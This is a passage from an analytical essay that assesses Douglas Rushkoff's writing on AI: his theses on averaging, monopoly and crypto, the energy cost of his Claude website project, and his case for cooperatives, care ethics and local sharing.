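The best evidence against a general pull to the average comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that could only repeat the prevailing view would not have disproved it. *The Decoder* reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In mathematics, though, a model can try many improbable ideas and discard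 those that fail. There is no such test for a metaphor, and someone who needs a slogan quickly will probably take the first one offered. Rushkoff mistakes a common result of casual use for a limit on what the models can do.

His argument is much weaker when he applies the idea to politics. In *AI Could Move Society Toward Its Standardization to the Mean* (2025), he suggests that governments are drifting towards feudalism and authoritarianism because these have been the most common forms of government in Western history. He doesn't explain how the way a chatbot chooses its words could have this effect on a state.

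### From sameness to monopoly

Because of this sameness, Rushkoff thinks firms using AI can profit only as monopolies. In 2025 he added that firms which hand their skills over to AI become mere customers of the technology companies, which profit from everyone. He compares these firms to streaming services such as Netflix and Disney, which rent their computing from Amazon.

Rushkoff is right that a tool every competitor has gives none of them an edge. But film studios use the same cameras and editing software, and they compete through their actors, writers and back catalogues. When a shared tool lowers everyone's costs, competing companies usually pass much of the saving on to customers. Profits may fall, but companies can survive without becoming monopolies. Netflix, for example, rents computing power from Amazon and still competes with Amazon's own streaming service.

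Rushkoff's more recent writing also counts against him. In September 2026 he pointed out that Alibaba and other Chinese companies offer AI for free, which makes it, in his words, a commodity that can be "rug-pulled" (crypto slang for a project's backers suddenly abandoning it). A company cannot easily monopolise something that its rivals give away. Any monopoly is more likely to be in the scarce things that all these models need, above all advanced chips.

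### The new face on crypto

Rushkoff makes his most sweeping claim about AI and money in *Money is a Forever Chemical, AI is Forever Slop* (September 2026), an essay centred on chips. He begins with the Middle Ages, when people used local currencies that lost value over time, so they were good for trading but useless for hoarding. Kings banned these currencies and forced everyone to borrow royal coin at interest. Since borrowers had to repay more than they received, the economy had to keep growing. Rushkoff compares this permanent money to PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in non-stick pans, which spread everywhere and never break down.

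In his account, cryptocurrency is a purer form of the same thing, a worthless product that gives people an excuse to burn fuel and buy chips. When interest in it faded, NFTs (tradable certificates attached to digital images) gave it a new appeal. When the NFT market crashed too, AI became the justification for using the metals, energy and chips. He calls AI "just the new face on crypto" and says its primary purpose was to "keep the Nvidia chips in production".

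The medieval part is unreliable. Rushkoff says Philip the Fair of France sent the Knights Templar to kill anyone who used other money. Philip actually arrested the Templars in 1307 and later burned their leaders. He also debased his own coins so often that they were a poor way to store wealth.

The story about chips has more evidence behind it. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used to depend on "miners", who ran graphics chips to process transactions and earn new coins. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method that needs no mining, and ChatGPT came out eleven weeks later. Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, did lose one group of customers shortly before it gained another. Some companies moved from mining to AI. CoreWeave, for example, started out mining Ethereum and now rents Nvidia chips to AI developers.

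Nvidia certainly profits from AI, but that doesn't make its profits the reason for AI, and the amounts are far too different for AI to have been a substitute for crypto mining. In the financial year ending in January 2022, Nvidia's special mining chips brought in about $550 million. Miners also bought ordinary gaming cards, but all of Nvidia's gaming sales that year came to about $12.5 billion. Three years later its data-centre business, which mostly serves AI, brought in about $115 billion. Bitcoin's miners, whom Rushkoff also mentions, had long since moved to specialised machines that don't use Nvidia's chips. AI researchers had also been training neural networks on Nvidia's chips since well before NFTs existed.

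Rushkoff also compares AI tokens to crypto tokens. He writes that AI companies, like crypto, measure their results in tokens, and that in both cases people turn electricity, water and thought into dead symbols. He admits that the two kinds of token are different but insists that "the metaphor holds". The metaphor is fairly weak, because people own and sell crypto tokens in the hope that the price will rise, while an AI token is a unit of use, more like a kilowatt-hour. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. Nobody buys these tokens as an investment, and customers are pleased when the price falls.

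But tokens are a bad measure of what AI is worth. O'Shei notes that on one set of tests, Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model. It also got the top score, but wordier models aren't generally more useful, and a company that boasts about how many tokens it sells may only be selling longer output.

Rushkoff says that AI became a new space race "even without a demonstrated function". That was arguable in 2022, but no longer true when he wrote it, five months after he had used Claude to organise thousands of his own files. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. People and firms are paying for something they use. The companies may still never earn back what they spend on chips, just as many investors in Britain's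 railways lost their money in the 1840s even though the railways were useful.

### Doctorow's bubble

The science fiction writer and digital rights activist Cory Doctorow also thinks that AI is a bubble, but he has a better explanation of why investors believe in it. In a lecture that Willison (2025) quotes, he says AI companies promise investors that when your boss replaces you with AI, he will keep half of your salary and give the other half to the AI company. Rushkoff came close to this in 2024, when he wrote that digital businesses attract venture capital only if they can show that they will grow without needing workers. Unlike the theory that AI is a new front for crypto, Doctorow's version explains who is expected to pay for all those chips and with what money.

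Doctorow (2026) says in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* that the promise is false, because the systems can't do what their salesmen say. But bosses only have to believe the salesmen for workers to lose their jobs, and the workers who remain may then become what he calls reverse centaurs. In *Cory Doctorow*, an interview with Lacy, he explains that a centaur is someone who chooses a technology for help, as a cyclist chooses a bicycle, while a reverse centaur has to serve as an accessory to a machine. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, he predicts that most of today's models will disappear when the investment stops, because it won't pay to keep the data centres running.

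The Remote Labor Index makes it much harder for Rushkoff to say that AI can't do people's jobs. The best agent used to finish one project in forty, and now one can finish two in five. Hong's results suggest that Rushkoff isn't wrong yet about whole jobs, but his argument gets weaker with each new model because it depends on AI being incompetent.

The bubble could burst even if AI does the work very well. Investors are counting on AI companies to collect something like half of each lost salary, which is possible only if employers can't get similar AI for less. If several companies sell models of similar quality, or Chinese companies give them away, prices will fall towards the cost of running the models. Employers and their customers would then keep most of the savings, the people who paid for the data centres would lose money, and the workers would not get their jobs back. Rushkoff's passing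 remark about free Chinese AI is a better reason to expect a crash than anything he says about crypto.

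## Which uses of AI does he defend, and what does he want instead?

Rushkoff has never asked people to give up AI. In February 2023, in an essay that compared OpenAI to the conquistadors, he wrote that "the answer is not to reject AI". In June 2026 he complained that he was getting a reputation as an AI curmudgeon. He doesn't mind people using AI to organise folders, turn out routine reports or analyse data, but he objects when they use it to write a novel or a love letter, or in place of the judgement that someone is paying them for.

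### The book with the invented quotations

He drew that line in *Grifters Gonna Grift*, an essay about a book on AI and truth. He doesn't name its author and asks readers to consider doing the same. The author had interviewed Rushkoff for an hour on Zoom. When the proofs arrived, they included quotations from him that he disagreed with, and a term, "ground truth", that he says he has never used. He obtained the recordings, transcribed them and found nothing close to the quotations. The author suggested that they might be paraphrases and that it would be easier to change them than to look for them. Rushkoff concluded that an AI had written the book. By his account, the *New York Times* reported within a week of publication that it contained invented quotations, and the author said he had not meant to fabricate anyone's views.

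Rushkoff criticizes himself too, mainly for joining the man's advisory board out of fear of missing something important. He also wrote replacement quotations to fit the chapter's argument, so the author could print different words that Rushkoff hadn't said in the interview either.

The story shows a weakness in how he separates acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Finding a quotation in a transcript is clerical work, much closer to organising files than to writing a novel, yet the book failed most obviously there. An AI that misdates an article in an archive makes the same kind of mistake, but it is harder to notice. People also need to ask whether anyone will check the result, not only how much the task means to them. Rushkoff's practical advice is consistent with this, since he says the author should at least have given the AI the transcripts.

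Rushkoff also told Jon, in *Douglas Rushkoff Interview*, that people should use AI after they have done their main thinking, for instance to suggest philosophers who might support a finished argument. He had asked an AI to search 200 of his columns for book proposal ideas. It kept treating each column's subject as the main idea of the book, and he needed a few days to recover his own train of thought. Claude did much better at preparing a foundation's payment requests from spreadsheets and PDFs, which saved him four or five hours.

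His 2024 idea of using AI to detect clichés follows the same rule. After an AI wrote a scene almost identical to one in his graphic novel, Rushkoff decided that writers should treat such a match as a sign to take a break. A more reliable test would be to give a model only the premise and ask it for the scene fifty times, as Liwei Jiang and colleagues did with metaphors for time. An idea that appears in many of the answers is probably a cliché.

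"Value the human", the command he added to *Program or Be Programmed*, gives a broader reason for the line. He asked Gizmodo whether people should keep offering usefulness as their main quality if machines really are more useful than they are. This explains the love letter well, because a letter from a machine would miss the point of getting one even if it were better written. It explains paid judgement less well, because a patient may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a more human one.

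### Five hours and five dollars

In April 2026, Rushkoff used Claude to rebuild his website, which he calls his first real AI project. He did it partly in reaction to campaigns that called even a single prompt unethical. His old site broke whenever its software had a security update, and he had a few thousand articles, interviews, videos and podcasts in different formats. He installed Claude on his Mac so it could work directly on his files, then put everything in one folder and described the pages he wanted. About five hours later he had a new site with a searchable archive, a job he thinks would otherwise have taken a month. He can now paste in a link to an upcoming talk and have Claude add it to the site. The site also has a menu of the designs he rejected, because he wanted to be open about the process.

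He worried about the web designer he hadn't hired, and said he wouldn't want the students who work for him to have to catalogue his archive. But by his own argument about beginners, a student might have learned a lot from cataloguing thirty years of his work, even if it was tedious.

Rushkoff had expected the project to use as much energy as a return flight to Istanbul. When he checked, he had used just under five dollars' worth of tokens. He reasoned that even if Anthropic were using four times as much energy as it charged him for, that would be only twenty dollars' worth.

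If a data centre pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, twenty dollars buys 200 kilowatt-hours (or twice that at 5 cents), about what an average American home uses in a week. That is more energy than you might expect from "twenty bucks", but far less than the flight uses. Airlines burn very roughly 3 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 kilometres, so the 16,000-kilometre round trip from New York to Istanbul takes about 480 litres, which contain some 4,600 kilowatt-hours.

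He probably used much less than 200 kilowatt-hours, because Anthropic's prices also have to help pay for chips, buildings and staff. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, 200 kilowatt-hours would cover more than 800,000 prompts. An agent working through long files uses far more energy per step. Epoch AI estimated the same year that a query with 100,000 tokens of input could use about 40 watt-hours. A five-dollar job with a hundred such queries, which is a high guess, would use 4 kilowatt-hours.

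Rushkoff also wondered whether he had used more energy than someone protesting on TikTok against his website. The International Energy Agency has estimated that streaming an hour of video uses about 0.08 kilowatt-hours. By that estimate, 3,000 people watching a one-minute protest video would use about as much energy as he did.

His twenty dollars don't account for everything. Investors may have paid for the energy used to train the model, though this could be small when spread over many users. For example, 100 gigawatt-hours shared among 50 million people is 2 kilowatt-hours each. Making the chips also takes energy. Rushkoff asked how much water he had used but never answered the question. He couldn't have judged it from the price of the tokens, because the harm depends on how scarce water is where the data centre draws it. An electricity bill also doesn't measure the harm that cobalt mining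 does to miners.

Small amounts of energy per job can also add up to a very large total. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected that amount to more than double by 2030. Rushkoff has a good reply to people who think a single prompt is an environmental outrage, but his tally of the energy used per job cannot settle whether anyone should build another data centre.

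### An Amazon killer in a vegan restaurant

He finished the website just in time for a hackathon that he and a friend had organised in the back room of Caravan of Dreams, a struggling vegan restaurant in the East Village. One participant was using AI to compare intentional communities and find out why most fail. Rushkoff's favourite project was an "I have/I need" board, where neighbours list what they can give and what they want. The software would match bicycles by distance, conversation by language and clothes by style. He called it "an Amazon killer", and the prototype cost less than five dollars.

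Neighbours have had boards like this for years. Freecycle, a network for giving things away, started in Arizona in 2003 and attracted millions of members without visibly harming Amazon. Amazon's strength is its warehouses and deliveries, and someone has to buy a bicycle before a child can pass it on. But AI makes it much cheaper for a group to build a board with its own rules. The group still needs moderators, enough neighbours to make matches likely, and someone who can repair code that none of its members wrote.

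Rushkoff wonders whether activists could use the same tools to build worker-owned alternatives to Uber and Amazon. In 2021, the Drivers Cooperative launched a driver-owned ride-hailing service in New York. Thousands of drivers signed up, but the service remained much smaller than Uber. Cheaper software would have been of limited help, because passengers want the app with the most cars and drivers want the one with the most passengers. Uber had spent billions of dollars of investors' money to attract both.

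In *The Joy of Becoming Worthless…except to each other* (2025), Rushkoff points to a more successful model, the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. They employ about 70,000 people, so worker ownership can succeed on a large scale. But Mondragon has its own bank, social insurance and university, and it competes in world markets, which makes it a better argument for building large institutions than for staying local.

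He would also like to see small language models on public or community servers. He told Jon that they "would totally make more sense" than several competing "everything machines", though he admitted he doesn't know the technology well enough to make a substantive case. One of his examples is NotebookLM, which draws its answers from documents the user supplies. Google runs it on its large Gemini models, so the example supports limiting a model's sources, but not making the model smaller or giving it to the community.

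Communities can already run models that companies release for free, including some of the Chinese ones Rushkoff worries about. A community that did this would own the server, but a distant company would still decide how to train the model.

### Money without jobs

When a CNN interviewer asked about the unemployment problem, Rushkoff replied, "what about the unemployment solution?" He said he didn't really want a job and doubted that anyone else did. He wanted money, goods and a meaningful part in society. He thinks AI takes these away only if people need a job to get a share of what society produces.

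In *The Joy of Becoming Worthless* he imagines how the owners of AI might do without people. AIs would do the work, earn cryptocurrency and spend it on the energy and computing power they need, so they would replace customers as well as workers. He doesn't believe this will happen, but he thinks that if it did, the rich would lose interest in food and housing, and everyone else could treat these as commons and go back to working for each other. He compares this to owners releasing slaves they no longer have a use for.

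The comparison undermines his argument. Most of the people freed from slavery in the American South got no land, and many became sharecroppers for landowners. Rushkoff opens the same essay by warning that investors will buy up the farms of bankrupt soybean growers and take the farmers back as sharecroppers, which implies that investors are still interested in food.

He also says very little about where the money would come from. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion a year would cover about eleven days of that, even if they spent it on nothing else. Rushkoff mentioned a universal basic income as a possibility in April 2026, but in 2018 he had called it Silicon Valley's latest scam, arguing that people would spend the money with the same companies and own no more than before. At the time, he preferred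 giving people a share of the assets. That fits his complaint about concentrated wealth much better, but it would take legislation.

### An agent of care

In *Embracing Apocalypse* (2026), Rushkoff explains how he came to presentist ethics, his view that acting rightly depends on how people treat one another now, not on predicted results. A few years before the pandemic, he was about to fly to California to talk to activists about averting apocalypse when an elderly relative went into hospital with pneumonia. He sat with her through the nights, at first resenting that he could do nothing useful. Then he put his hand on hers and felt that she was drawing on his nervous system as she died. He says the experience turned him from an agent of change into "an agent of care".

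He now thinks of civilisation as a dying patient, and wants people to make its collapse gentler by getting to know their neighbours, looking after old people in extreme weather and buying less.

In the hospital, though, the antibiotics had failed and blood tests showed that the woman's body was shutting down. Rushkoff has no comparable evidence about civilisation. He also hedges, recalling a nurse who told his father that accepting hospice care didn't mean he had to die. He thinks enough care might avert some catastrophes. If so, it makes sense to ask which actions would avert the most. He asked a similar question in April, when he wanted people to weigh what they make with AI against its downsides.

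His acceptance of collapse is awkward because he has spent years mocking rich men for expecting it. In *The Intentional Collapse*, Rushkoff criticised the billionaires for believing that they could do little about an impending disaster. His website describes the real problem as "the worldview that makes collapse seem inevitable". A passage on the Mindset published by Big Think includes the statements that "nothing is inevitable" and that "we are not yet over the cliff". Yet in *Why I'm Getting Weird*, Rushkoff wrote that it felt as though we had already gone over it. He may have changed his mind, but he dates his acceptance of collapse to about five years ago, which would be before *Survival of the Richest* came out.

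He can fairly answer that, although he and the billionaires both expect civilisation to collapse, he plans to share food while they plan to lock it away from their guards. But his ethics doesn't depend on that prediction, because checking on an elderly neighbour is worth doing whether or not civilisation collapses.

### Borrowing a drill

Critics have long found Rushkoff's remedies too small. The *New York Journal of Books* complained that the way forward in his *Survival of the Richest* was "all over in a paragraph".

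In *Borrow a Drill, Save the World* (2025), Rushkoff answers such critics with a story. He needs to hang a portrait of his daughter and could buy a cheap drill, use it once and eventually throw it away. Instead he borrows one from his neighbour Bob, who insists on doing the job himself. Rushkoff then has to invite Bob to a barbecue, which means inviting the rest of the block too, and soon the neighbours are sharing two lawnmowers. When he tells this story, business people object that sharing would ruin the drill company, and activists object that it is too small to matter. He thinks both are trapped in "the mindset of scale". In July 2026 he said that care doesn't have to scale up, "just out". In his view, habits can spread from one block to another, slowly enough for everyone to adjust.

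Sharing with neighbours makes sense for drills, which most households hardly use, and in storms, when neighbours may arrive long before the government does, but it is a poor answer to the power that frightens Rushkoff most. In his April essay, the scariest of the tech billionaires is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, who told investors in 2024 that constant AI surveillance would keep citizens on their best behaviour. Rushkoff reports that Oracle had just announced government permission to run generative AI on federal data, including Medicare records. Patients can't get their records back by sharing with neighbours, but Congress could restrict what Oracle does with them.

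Rushkoff supports using the law. In the Big Think passage he calls for monopoly law, environmental regulation and organised labour in a single sentence, and in 2017 he wrote a *Fast Company* column titled *It’s Time To Break Up Amazon*. But in his essays on AI he offers no comparable plan for who should own the models or what data a government may give them. He suggested to Jon that perhaps a tenth of the population could devote itself to politics while the rest got on with care. Thirty million committed activists would have considerable power, but they would need to know what to demand.

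The history of cooperatives suggests he doesn't have to choose. In 1844, 28 people opened a cooperative shop in Rochdale, in the north of England, and other towns copied it, much as Rushkoff hopes neighbours will copy the tool library. Parliament gave such societies their own legal form in 1852. In 1862 it limited their members' liability and let the societies invest in one another, and in 1863 the societies used that freedom to found a wholesale business they owned together.
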